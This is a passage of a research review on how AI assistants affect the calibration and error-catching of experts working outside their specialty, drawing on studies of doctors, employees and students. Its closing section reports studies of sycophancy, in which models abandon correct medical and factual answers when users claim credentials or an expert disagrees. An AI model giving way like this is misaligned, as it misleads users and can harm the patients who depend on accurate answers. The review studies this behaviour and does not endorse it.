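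Of the 57 participants, 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program, so for them the biological coding tasks were fairly close to work in a neighbouring field. But Zhang and colleagues treated them as novices and reported calibration only by whether participants had AI, so the results don't show whether a technical background made anyone more overconfident.

### Ignoring good advice

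Overconfidence may also lead people to use AI too little. Koch cites an experiment on this from *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). Its 249 participants answered logic questions, saw an AI system's answer to each, and chose whether to change their own. The researchers arranged for the AI to be right on four of every six questions. After the first six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

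The 101 people who overrated their scores were more reluctant to take the AI's advice than people who judged their scores accurately. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for the other group. They got 45% of their final answers right, compared with 61% for the other group. They would have got 67% right by copying the AI every time.

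These figures don't show that overconfidence makes people ignore advice, because ignoring advice can itself put someone in the overconfident group. Suppose two equally confident people each expect to get four questions right. One follows the AI throughout, gets four right and counts as accurate. The other ignores it, gets two right and counts as overrating herself by two.

In a more direct test, He and colleagues also tried correcting people's views of their own performance. Some participants took a short tutorial that marked their answers and explained their mistakes. Those who had overrated themselves then judged their scores more accurately, but they switched to the AI's answer 36% of the time instead of 31%, a small increase that could be due to chance. If overconfidence were the main reason for ignoring the AI, one would expect a clearer change.

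When participants saw the AI's advice may explain why they followed it so readily in the experiment by Fernandes and resisted it in the one by He. In He's experiment, participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so those who felt sure had a reason to reject its advice, and accepting it meant admitting a mistake. Fernandes's participants had to consult ChatGPT before answering. Many never worked out an answer of their own, and they may have felt sure because of the advice.

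In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or an office retreat. In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see an AI-written plan, and those who asked for one tended to be less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive AI advice or not. Receiving it raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

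### Taking credit for help

Some of that extra self-confidence may be deserved, since people can learn from a good plan. But the researchers had removed an important step from every AI-written plan, and people who relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss the gap.

A cardiologist could make both kinds of mistake. If she is already sure of the usual gabapentin dose, she may reject the assistant's warning about the kidneys. If she asks with an open mind and gets the right dose, she may feel that she understands dosing in kidney disease and prescribe the next drug without asking. Taking credit for one answer could then lead her to ignore the assistant later, though none of these experiments followed people long enough to observe this.

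Psychologists studied the same mistake before chatbots existed. Colombatto and colleagues cite three studies, from 2015, 2021 and 2023, which found that looking things up on the internet inflates people's confidence in their own knowledge. In the 2015 study, by Matthew Fisher and colleagues, people who had searched online for explanations rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics. Their confidence spread further than the claim about adjacent expertise requires, since that claim only concerns related topics. But the participants were not experts, and their added confidence came from the feeling of having just found an answer.

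People seem to lose track of what they contributed when help comes too easily. *Harder Than You Think* reports eight experiments with 2,440 people, who judged their own ability more accurately when help came after a delay or when they had to choose to receive it. A delay gives people time to notice that they are stuck. People usually have to ask a chatbot for help, but it then answers within seconds, so they don't get that delay.

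Taking credit for an assistant's help is mainly harmful when people haven't learned what it showed them. Koch describes a field experiment in which nearly 1,000 students practised mathematics, some of them with a basic GPT-4 chatbot. Compared with the control group, the chatbot users did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later test without it. A chatbot user who judged her ability by her practice results would have overestimated it.

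Students who use AI don't always overrate themselves. *Beyond Access* (2026) compared statistics undergraduates' self-assessments with how well they performed without help. It found that 33% of those who had studied without AI were overconfident by more than ten points, compared with 19% of those who had used AI freely and 21% of those who had used it with guidance. The students with unrestricted AI tended to underrate themselves, perhaps because they knew how much of the work the AI had done or because its explanations showed them how much they still had to learn.

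### When help lowers confidence

*Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026) also reports underconfidence, in an experiment on cognitive offloading, or handing over mental work. People made diagnostic decisions with different amounts of support for memory and judgment. Those who handed over the judgment became overconfident, while those who handed over both judgment and memory became underconfident. People without any help matched their confidence to their accuracy best.

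One possible explanation is that people who still have to remember the relevant facts feel they have done the work, and so treat the AI's judgment as their own. Those who hand over everything may feel they have no basis for confidence. This would fit the statistics students who used AI freely, but not Fernandes's participants, many of whom pasted in whole problems and still overestimated their performance. They may have trusted ChatGPT so much that doing little themselves didn't worry them.

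The finding that unaided people were best calibrated also conflicts with the biology study, where people with AI were better calibrated. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Without AI, Zhang's novices were working far beyond their ability, so they had plenty of room to improve.

An expert in a neighbouring field may lack facts more than skill. A cardiologist who got only the missing facts about kidneys from an AI assistant would still make the judgment herself. If the assistant also recommended a dose, it would take over that judgment, which Cheatle and Banks's results suggest could raise or lower her confidence.

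None of these researchers selected participants for their expertise in a neighbouring field. The closest group was 13 people in Fernandes and colleagues' Study 1 who had taken the law-school test before, and they scored slightly lower than the others. Koch predicts that expertise will protect people, because experts can judge their competence by more than how polished an answer looks. That is plausible in their own field, but a cardiologist may judge an answer about kidneys by how well it fits what she knows about hearts. To learn whether this helps or misleads her, researchers would have to compare cardiologists with accountants, both with and without an assistant, and ask both groups how well they expect to do in each case.

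## Can experts catch an AI's mistakes in a field next to their own?

Experts catch some of an AI's mistakes in a neighbouring field, but probably fewer than specialists do. In an experiment with chest X-rays, internists and emergency doctors resisted wrong advice about 38% of the time, and even radiologists did so only about 50% of the time.

Failing to catch mistakes is a separate problem from overconfidence. Many people overrate their performance with AI, but even people who are suitably unsure of an AI's answers can act on a wrong one because they can't tell it is wrong.

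### Writing articles outside one's own job

An experiment at IG Group, a British online trading company, compared people working in their own field, a neighbouring one and an unrelated one. Employees outlined and then wrote an article for the company's website (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025, *The GenAI Wall Effect*). The experiment took place in 2024 and had 78 participants, according to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026). Twelve were web analysts, who regularly write such articles. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who work in the same department and know roughly what the analysts do but had no experience writing articles. The other 40 were technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists, with no background in marketing or writing.

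The researchers randomly gave some participants IG's own AI tool, and company executives graded the results from 1 to 5. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these average grades:

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts (own field) | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists (neighbouring field) | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
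| Technology specialists (unrelated field) | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

Harvard Business Review gives the technology specialists' articles a grade of 3.42 without AI, but Rand gives 3.42 as their grade with it. Either way, AI hardly changed the quality of their articles. Across all groups, it cut the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

With AI, all three groups wrote outlines of about the same quality. AI raised the average grade by more than a point for the marketing and technology specialists, but by only 0.3 for the analysts, who had less to gain. On the articles, the marketing specialists nearly matched the analysts, while the technology specialists scored at least half a point lower. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI can no longer meaningfully narrow the gap between outsiders and insiders the "GenAI wall".

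Interviews with the participants suggest why a neighbouring background helped. Candelon and Bojinov (2026) explain in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* that marketing specialists and analysts both thought about engaging customers and reaching a particular audience, so the marketing specialists could tell which parts of an AI draft worked and improve the rest. The technology specialists treated the article as technical documentation. They wrote drafts too short to do well in search engines and cut the lines that invited readers to act. One data scientist who hadn't fully understood the AI's suggestions recalled, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Outlines caused less trouble because they follow a template that even a newcomer can judge.

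Harvard Business Review reports that many technology specialists pasted in the AI's text without editing it. If that was the main problem, the drafts weren't good enough, and a better model would help. But if the main problem was the edits other specialists made, they should have left the drafts alone. Grades for the unedited drafts would help settle which it was.

The results are less firm than the wall metaphor suggests. Harvard Business Review says the analysts wrote the best articles without AI, but it gives no unaided grade for the marketing specialists' articles, so it is unclear how much AI contributed to their 3.92. The study also had only 12 analysts, or about six with AI if the researchers split them evenly. With so few people, a difference of 0.04 doesn't show that the marketing specialists were as good as the analysts.

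The experiment measured quality, not confidence. Rand quotes Iavor Bojinov, one of the researchers, as saying that "AI makes you feel like you can do anything", but the grades can't show whether participants felt that way about their articles. The executives also graded clarity and competent writing, so the results are better evidence of how well people recognise good work than of how well they catch false statements.

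Knowing a neighbouring field seems to have helped here, but that doesn't refute Mars's theory that experts go wrong where two fields look alike and work differently. Marketing and article-writing mostly work the same way, since much of what engages a customer also engages a reader. A cardiologist's sense of a normal dose may be less reliable for a drug that the kidneys clear.

### Most useful where it is hardest to check

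In *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research*, Hayati, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed 15 researchers whose projects took them outside their main field. Some, such as a polymer chemist working in materials science, had moved to a neighbouring field. Others, such as a machine-learning researcher working on virology, had gone further. For one to two weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used ChatGPT and its Deep Research mode, which searches for sources and writes a report with citations. They recorded their goals and results, and gave interviews afterwards.

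At the start of the study, 12 of the 15 participants (80%) rated their confidence in their primary area at 8 or more out of 10. Only four (27%) were that confident in their secondary area, where the most common ratings were 3 and 5. The study did not test their knowledge, so it can't show whether they were still overconfident there.

The participants valued AI most in the field they knew less well. One participant found little new in its answers about operations management, her own subject, but said that on labour economics it was "also educating me". They were also worse at checking its answers in that field. The machine-learning researcher admitted to being "not a good verifier of the area". Hayati and colleagues call this the expertise paradox, in which AI is most useful to people where they are least able to verify its answers.

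The study had only 15 participants and did not measure accuracy, so it describes this problem better than it shows how much harm the problem does. Participants rated whether each session had advanced their research, and a wrong answer can feel as helpful as a right one. They were also experienced researchers, and Hayati and colleagues think general research skills may have given them some basis for judging unfamiliar claims.

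Still, the paradox shows how AI could do harm even if nobody is overconfident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right in both cardiology and kidney medicine. A cardiologist notices and corrects eight of its ten mistakes in cardiology but only three of the ten in kidney medicine, and she leaves all the right answers alone:

wrong answers left in cardiology = 10 − 8 = 2

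wrong answers left in kidney medicine = 10 − 3 = 7

If she reports 93% confidence in her final answers about kidneys, she is perfectly calibrated, but seven patients get the wrong treatment, compared with two in her own field. Lowering her confidence would protect those patients only if it led her to look something up or call a nephrologist.

People don't always check an AI's citations, even when they know the subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check its citations. The others noticed wrong citations only by chance, probably because they had little time and didn't know that language models often invent references.

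### Wrong advice about X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors notice wrong advice. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 internists and emergency doctors. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Internists and emergency doctors often look at chest X-rays but have much less training in reading them, so radiology was close to a neighbouring field for them. Some doctors read that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but human experts had prepared all of it. The stated source made no clear difference to the doctors' accuracy.

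| Response to the two wrong diagnoses | Radiologists | Internists and emergency doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Followed both | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Followed one | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |

The middle row follows from the other two, because every doctor saw exactly two wrong diagnoses. It also lets us work out how often each group resisted wrong advice:

radiologists: 28.3% + (44.2% ÷ 2) = about 50%

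internists and emergency doctors: 17.3% + (40.9% ÷ 2) = about 38%

Radiologists were better at resisting wrong advice than internists and emergency doctors, but the quality of the advice affected both groups about equally. Accuracy was 40 percentage points higher with right advice than with wrong advice for radiologists, and 38 points higher for the other doctors. The radiologists may simply have been better at reading X-rays, whatever the advice. Because no group worked without advice, it is unclear how much the wrong diagnoses lowered accuracy and how much the right ones raised it.

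Both groups were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, so some doctors seem to have followed bad advice despite having doubts. Similarly, in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect AI recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. Doubt apparently isn't enough to make people reject bad advice if they don't know the right answer.

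The same team later tested 106 radiologists and 117 internists and emergency doctors, giving them only correct advice (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*). On some X-rays, arrows pointed to the area the suggested diagnosis was based on. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internists and emergency doctors. Radiologists' accuracy rose by 3.4 points, which could be due to chance. When the advice came with arrows and was labelled as coming from AI, accuracy was 87% among internists and emergency doctors and 95% among radiologists.

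These figures are little evidence of whether doctors can catch mistakes, because the researchers counted a diagnosis as accurate if the doctor agreed with the advice. A doctor who accepted everything would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped doctors see what was wrong with the patient, or they may just have made the advice more persuasive, in which case arrows on a wrong diagnosis would do harm. The arrows had little effect on confidence in either group.

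Even long experience in one's own field only partly protects against an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

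*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that less experienced readers may also gain the most when AI is right. In its results on detecting collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they used AI. Keeping AI away from doctors working outside their specialty would therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others.

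Specialists can also reject correct advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors examined patients' images for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet. Experts were more likely than non-experts to switch from a correct decision to a wrong one even though the AI's suggestion was correct. Non-experts were more likely to correct a wrong decision after seeing a correct suggestion.

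### General cardiologists and inherited heart disease

A randomised trial offers better evidence on doctors who use a modern chatbot in a neighbouring field. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had nine general cardiologists assess test results from 107 real patients at a clinic for inherited heart disease. General cardiologists would usually refer such patients to a subspecialist. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one of them with help from AMIE, an experimental medical system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. Subspecialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AI.

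The subspecialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the AI-assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. Overall, the subspecialists preferred the AI-assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%, and rated the rest as ties.

The cardiologists said AMIE had made them more confident in 52.3% of cases. Some of that added confidence was probably deserved, since they also made fewer errors. But the researchers asked only whether confidence had changed, so the answers can't show whether the cardiologists' confidence matched their accuracy.

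The trial is less informative about how well the cardiologists caught AMIE's mistakes. In 6.5% of cases, they reported a hallucination (AI output with no basis in the patient's records) that was likely to be clinically significant. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify most hallucinations, but the cardiologists could only report the ones they noticed. Fourteen AI-assisted assessments still contained significant errors. Some may have been AMIE's mistakes that the cardiologist missed, and others may have been the cardiologist's own. Researchers could measure how often cardiologists catch mistakes by planting some in the AI's answers, much as Gaube and colleagues did with the X-rays.

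The conditions were also favourable because the developers had refined AMIE using feedback from specialists at the judges' centre, and the cardiologists could consult the original scans and test reports.

A doctor's specialty may matter less when a tool makes one well-defined prediction. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026), both lung-cancer experts and non-experts better predicted how patients would do on immunotherapy when they used an AI tool that explained its predictions.

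### A scan, a trust fund and a manuscript

In the cardiology trial, a general cardiologist caught one of AMIE's mistakes. AMIE had stated that a patient had left ventricular hypertrabeculation, an excess of muscular ridges inside the heart's main pumping chamber, but the imaging report didn't mention it. When the cardiologist questioned the claim, AMIE acknowledged that the report showed no such abnormality. The cardiologist could catch the mistake without special knowledge of inherited disease by comparing the claim with the report. The correction is weak evidence that AMIE is reliable, because an assistant that agrees whenever an expert objects would have done the same.

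In another case, AMIE concluded that one of two measurements of a patient's heart function must be wrong because they disagreed. The patient's chart, which AMIE had no access to, showed that both were right and that the patient had received treatment between the two tests. The cardiologists needed only their ordinary knowledge that treatment can change how well a heart pumps to resolve the question.

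*Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a New York court decision, describes an expert witness on trustees' duties who estimated what a trust had lost by keeping a house in the Bahamas. The estimate took him outside his field, into property and the calculation of damages, and the judge noted that he had no expertise in real estate. He cross-checked his calculations with the chatbot Microsoft Copilot, but could not recall what he had asked it or say what sources it had used.

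The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 would have grown to if invested in a particular fund. The answers ranged from about $948,000 to $951,000, a difference of about 0.3%. The witness's own mistakes were much larger. He started his calculation more than three years too early, omitted the proceeds of the house's eventual $485,000 sale from his damages report, and didn't know the difference between two standard ways of calculating damages. Schopf rejected the witness's figures mainly because of mistakes like these, and discussed Copilot separately. A chatbot asked only to check the arithmetic may well confirm it, even when the starting date is wrong.

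In the third case, an organic chemist in Hayati and colleagues' study had a result she wanted to explain. Deep Research suggested an explanation from cell biology, her secondary field, and she used it in the discussion section of her manuscript. She found it useful, but the study did not check whether it was right. If it is wrong, a reviewer who knows cell biology may be the first to notice.

Cases like these can show how a check succeeds or fails, but not how often. Court records over-represent failures because the opposing lawyers are paid to find them. The cardiology trial's examples are mistakes that doctors noticed, and a wrong hypothesis that nobody noticed would not look like a failure. The cases also have no comparison group. The witness might well have made the same mistakes without Copilot, and an accountant might have spotted the false claim about the scan by reading the same report.

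### Fewer mistakes, but harder to notice

The models in these experiments are well behind the best models available in late 2026. Candelon and Bojinov expect the GenAI wall to shift as AI improves. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are probably harder to notice, because obvious mistakes are the easiest to find and fix.

Specialists find some mistakes hard to catch even in their own field. *DeepFact* (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims in AI-written research reports. The researchers secretly included claims whose correct verdict they already knew, some of which contained planted errors, such as an invented reference, a misreading of the evidence or a conclusion missing an important qualification. *DeepFact* describes the specialists' verification as unreliable. Someone from a neighbouring field would probably find a missing qualification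 especially hard to spot, because they would have to know that it belonged there.

People may also become less watchful when an assistant is nearly always right. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten mammogram suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, and even very experienced radiologists then accepted many of the wrong suggestions that followed. Fluent, confident language could add to the problem, though *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

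Fewer mistakes can still outweigh the greater difficulty of noticing them. An expert who checks an assistant's answers can make two kinds of error: missing its mistakes, and changing answers that were right:

errors left = (AI's wrong answers × share missed) + (AI's right answers × share wrongly changed)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model gets 80 of 100 questions about kidney drugs right. The cardiologist misses 40% of its mistakes and wrongly changes 5% of its right answers. A newer model gets 95 right, but its mistakes are so subtle that she misses 80% of them:

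older model: (20 × 40%) + (80 × 5%) = 12 errors

newer model: (5 × 80%) + (95 × 5%) = 8.75 errors

Her patients are better off with the newer model, even though she catches a much smaller share of its mistakes. But while her checking reduced the older model's errors from 20 to 12, it raises the newer model's from 5 to nearly 9. She catches only one of the newer model's five mistakes, so she adds errors overall if she wrongly changes more than one of its 95 right answers. The technology specialists at IG, who cut useful parts from good drafts, may have had the same problem.

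A cardiologist working outside her specialty still shouldn't accept every answer from a strong model. A few of its mistakes could be dangerous enough to justify checking them all, and she may know things about the patient that she hasn't included in her question. She would do better to change an answer only when she has a specific reason, such as a dosing table or a fact in the patient's chart, not just because it looks odd to her.

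An assistant could also make its answers easier for people from neighbouring fields to check. Hayati and colleagues suggest that it describe the evidence behind a claim and relate that evidence to methods the user already knows. A cardiologist may know little about gabapentin, but she has read many drug trials. If the assistant told her that its recommendation came from one small study without a control group, she would see why it might be wrong. The assistant would also have to tell her when a method she finds strange is standard in the other field, or she might reject good evidence.

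## Do assistants give way to users who claim expertise?

An assistant can correct a cardiologist's mistake about kidneys only if it keeps to the right answer when she objects. In the largest experiment described here, AI models usually kept to it, but they gave way more often to self-described doctors than to laypeople. Other studies of "expertise" mostly measured how models respond to users who quote an expert rather than users who claim to be one. None of them included a user from a neighbouring field.

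### A false claim from a doctor

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 500 health questions whose answers came from US National Institutes of Health websites. Another AI model wrote one plausible false claim for each question, and a licensed physician checked that the claims were false. A simulated user then made the claim, either along with the question or as an objection after the model had answered correctly.

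The researchers varied the user's role (four versions), the evidence offered for the claim (three), the timing (two) and whether the model's instructions already contained the verified answer (two). That makes 48 combinations, or 1.2 million trials across 500 questions, five models and ten repetitions.

| Claimed role | How the claim began | Gave way after a correct answer | Odds compared with a layperson |
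|---|---|---|---|
| Layperson | "I read online that" | 5.05% | 1 |
| Nurse | "In my clinical experience as a nurse practitioner, I've found that" | 5.77% | 1.23 |
| Medical student | "In my medical coursework I learned that" | 8.15% | 2.19 |
| Physician | "As a board-certified physician, I can tell you that" | 9.01% | 2.62 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The raw rates for physicians and laypeople give a smaller odds ratio than the table does:

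(9.01 ÷ 90.99) ÷ (5.05 ÷ 94.95) = 1.86

The published odds ratio of 2.62 comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between questions and between AI models. The AI models gave way far more often on some questions than on others, and averaging across them shrinks the odds ratio. Suppose an AI model gives way to laypeople half the time on one question and never on another. If claiming to be a physician multiplies the odds by 2.62, the rate on the first question rises from 50% to 72% and the rate on the second stays at zero. The average rates are then 25% for laypeople and 36% for physicians, which give an odds ratio of only about 1.7.

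In raw rates, models gave way to physicians in about nine of every 100 challenges, about four more than to laypeople, and kept to the right answer in the other 91.

The experiment can't fully isolate the effect of credentials, because the basis of the claim changed along with the user's role. The layperson had only read something online, the student had learned it on a course, and the nurse practitioner relied on experience. This may explain why models gave way more often to students than to nurse practitioners, who have finished their training and treat patients. A medical course is a better source for a textbook fact than one person's experience. A layperson and a physician who both said "I'm confident that" would make a fairer comparison.

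When the false claim came with the original question, models gave way less often to every group: 2.01% of the time for laypeople, 2.24% for nurses, 2.91% for physicians and 2.98% for students. The gap between physicians and laypeople was less than one percentage point.

The averages hide large differences between models. These are the rates at which each one gave way after a correct answer:

| Model | Layperson | Nurse | Medical student | Physician |
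|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.33% | 0.40% | 0.41% | 0.50% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.87% | 2.41% | 2.40% | 5.08% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 7.35% | 5.59% | 13.08% | 8.53% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.15% | 7.50% | 12.62% | 10.56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 9.78% | 13.21% | 12.69% | 20.81% |

All five models gave way more often to physicians than to laypeople. Qwen3 gave way to physicians nearly six times as often, Mistral only slightly more often. GPT-OSS-120B almost never gave way to anyone, but it also judged every trial, including its own. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human raters on a sample of about 480 trials, so lenient marking of its own answers probably doesn't explain its low rate, though a second judge would have been reassuring.

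Supplying the verified answer reduced how often models gave way, but less than one might hope. The rate fell from 3.73% to 1.34% when the false claim came with the question, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% when it came as an objection. The second drop looks small partly because only correct first answers were challenged, and the verified answer raised the share of correct first answers from 83.4% to 96.6%. This presumably added harder questions, on which models gave way more easily. In the statistical model, which adjusts for the question, the odds of giving way to an objection were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer. An assistant with the right gabapentin dose in its instructions might still drop it when a doctor objects.

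Fake guidelines and expert support raised the rate from 1.99% to 3.08% when they came with the question, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% when they came with an objection. Ping and colleagues analysed the written reasoning of two models and found that more of it assessed the user's claim and evidence after an objection. A cardiologist who objects by simply saying that the usual dose is fine may therefore have more influence than one who cites a bogus study.

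Models also gave way more often on questions about how common a disease is or who is at risk (16.6% of trials) than on questions about treatment (3.3%), the category that would include gabapentin.

### Giving way when unsure

A model that drops its answer may never have had a firm one. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate the two cases in seven models. They put each ten-option question to a model 100 times (50 times for GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model) and measured how much its answers varied. Their measure was Shannon entropy:

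H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of answers that chose option a, and the sum runs over all the options. If all 100 answers are the same, H is 0. Suppose instead that 50 answers choose A, 25 choose B and 25 choose C. Since −log₂ 0.5 is 1 and −log₂ 0.25 is 2,

H = (0.5 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.5 bits

The maximum, with the answers spread evenly over ten options, is about 3.3 bits.

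The researchers then gave the model a shorter version of the question, with the right answer and three wrong ones. Once it had chosen, they suggested a fifth option, which was always wrong, and asked it to decide between that and its first choice. They counted how often it switched:

| Subject | Average of seven models, certain (H = 0) | Average, unsure (H > 0) | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, unsure |
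|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Models generally switched more often when they had been unsure. The largest increase was for Llama 3.3 70B on economics, from 7.0% to 77.2%. But the models also switched on many questions they had answered the same way every time, so uncertainty can't fully explain the switching.

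Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy". That seems too strong, because in the main experiment they only asked the model to consider the new option and didn't say it was right, so a model that switched wasn't agreeing with anyone's stated view. Zero entropy also shows only that a model's answer is consistent, and a consistent answer can be wrong.

The link between uncertainty and giving way is still worrying when the user is an expert in a neighbouring field. An assistant is probably less reliable on rare facts about kidney dosing than on common ones. If so, it will give way most readily on the rare facts, which a cardiologist is also least likely to know.

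### Quoting an expert and claiming to be one

Guo and colleagues also tested what they call the user's perceived expertise, using three wordings. In the neutral wording, the user asked the model to consider the new option. In the assertive one, the user added that they believed it was correct, and in the authoritative one, they attributed it to "the attending physician" or "a panel of senior economists". The expert in the authoritative wording is a third party, and the user claims no expertise.

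Models generally switched answers more often with the authoritative wording, but the effect varied. Mistral 3.2 24B and Qwen 2.5 32B switched more often even when they had been certain, while for GPT-5.4 the wording changed only how switching rose with uncertainty. The wording also included a claim that an expert had just reviewed that specific question, which is better evidence than a job title. A panel of economists is also better evidence than one person.

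Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, varied the expert's rank. They tested 11 fairly small models on questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and added one sentence saying that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, say, B. On one set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% right with no endorsement. Its accuracy then changed as follows, in percentage points:

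| Who endorsed an answer | When they endorsed the right answer | When they endorsed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The physician's opinion influenced the model far more than anyone else's, whether it was right or wrong. The model did worse when a first-year student endorsed the right answer than when nobody did.

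Mammen and colleagues took each answer from the probabilities the model gave to the options, without letting it work through the problem first. That may explain some odd results in mathematics, where Qwen 2.5 14B got 29.5% right unaided and did better even when someone endorsed a wrong answer. It also weakens their finding that reasoning models are about as easy to mislead as others, because the reasoning models could not reason before answering.

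The ranks all belonged to the question's own field. A chief resident and a first-year student differ in level of training, while a cardiologist and a nephrologist work in neighbouring specialties. The study shows that models distinguish levels of training, but not whether they distinguish someone trained in the question's subject from someone trained in a different one.

In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (Tang and Lin, 2026), the expert is another AI assistant. Models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. They were then told, without reasons, that either another assistant or one "specialized in the domain" disagreed. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers without the expert label and 16.9% with it. Three other models also changed their answers more often with the label, by 2.6 to 5.2 percentage points,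 but Gemini 2.0 Flash did so slightly less often.

A specialist might seem to have different reasons for disagreeing than an unnamed assistant, so Tang and Lin ran a stricter test in which both gave the same two-sentence argument. The specialist label still raised the rate of changed answers by 4.4 to 5.6 points in three models. In four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, the combined increase was about 2 points.

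Some of those changes corrected mistakes. But a model that is usually right has many more correct answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. Suppose it gets 90 of 100 questions right and abandons 5% of its right answers under challenge, which costs it 4.5. It has only ten wrong answers, so it must fix 45% of them to break even, nine times the rate at which it abandons right ones. In general, if a is the share of answers that were right at first, revision raises accuracy only when

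share of wrong answers changed ÷ share of right answers changed > a ÷ (1 − a)

Of the nine models, only Claude Opus 4.8 met this condition when a specialist disagreed, and it hardly changed its answers. The others lost accuracy. The expert label wasn't always the cause, since anonymous disagreement also lowered accuracy. The label led Claude Sonnet 4 to change more answers but had no clear effect on its accuracy.

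A hint of doubt can greatly reduce an expert's influence on an assistant. When the researchers added "but they may be wrong" to the description of the specialist, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers instead of 7.8%. A cardiologist who mentions that kidneys aren't her field might make an assistant less likely to abandon a correct answer. If so, the short disclaimer that Gerken recommends to experts would also be useful when they talk to assistants, but the researchers didn't test disclaimers from users.

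### Does the user matter at all?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that research on sycophancy focuses too much on the user. In their view, models revise their answers in response to any information in a prompt, and give too much weight to the user's unsupported opinion.

One study tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on questions they had answered correctly. For each question, the prompts supported the same wrong answer but attributed it to different sources, such as the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. The models followed the user more often than the friend, but less often than the professor and other credible sources. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, the models switched to the source's answer more often than to the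 user's.

If models agree with users to please them, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. To test this, the researchers told models either that the user would read the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief swayed models by about the same amount in both cases. Models could also produce this result by ignoring what they were told about who would read the answer, so the researchers checked separately that the models understood this information and could act on it.

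These results make it less likely that models agree with users only to win their approval. The user still had more influence than a friend, so the results don't show that the user is irrelevant. Training that rewards agreement could also have taught models to give users' opinions too much weight, even in answers that no user will see.

Shapira and colleagues found that models that resist users also tend to resist good information. In a further test, half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% from a credible source, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Instructions against sycophancy lowered both rates.

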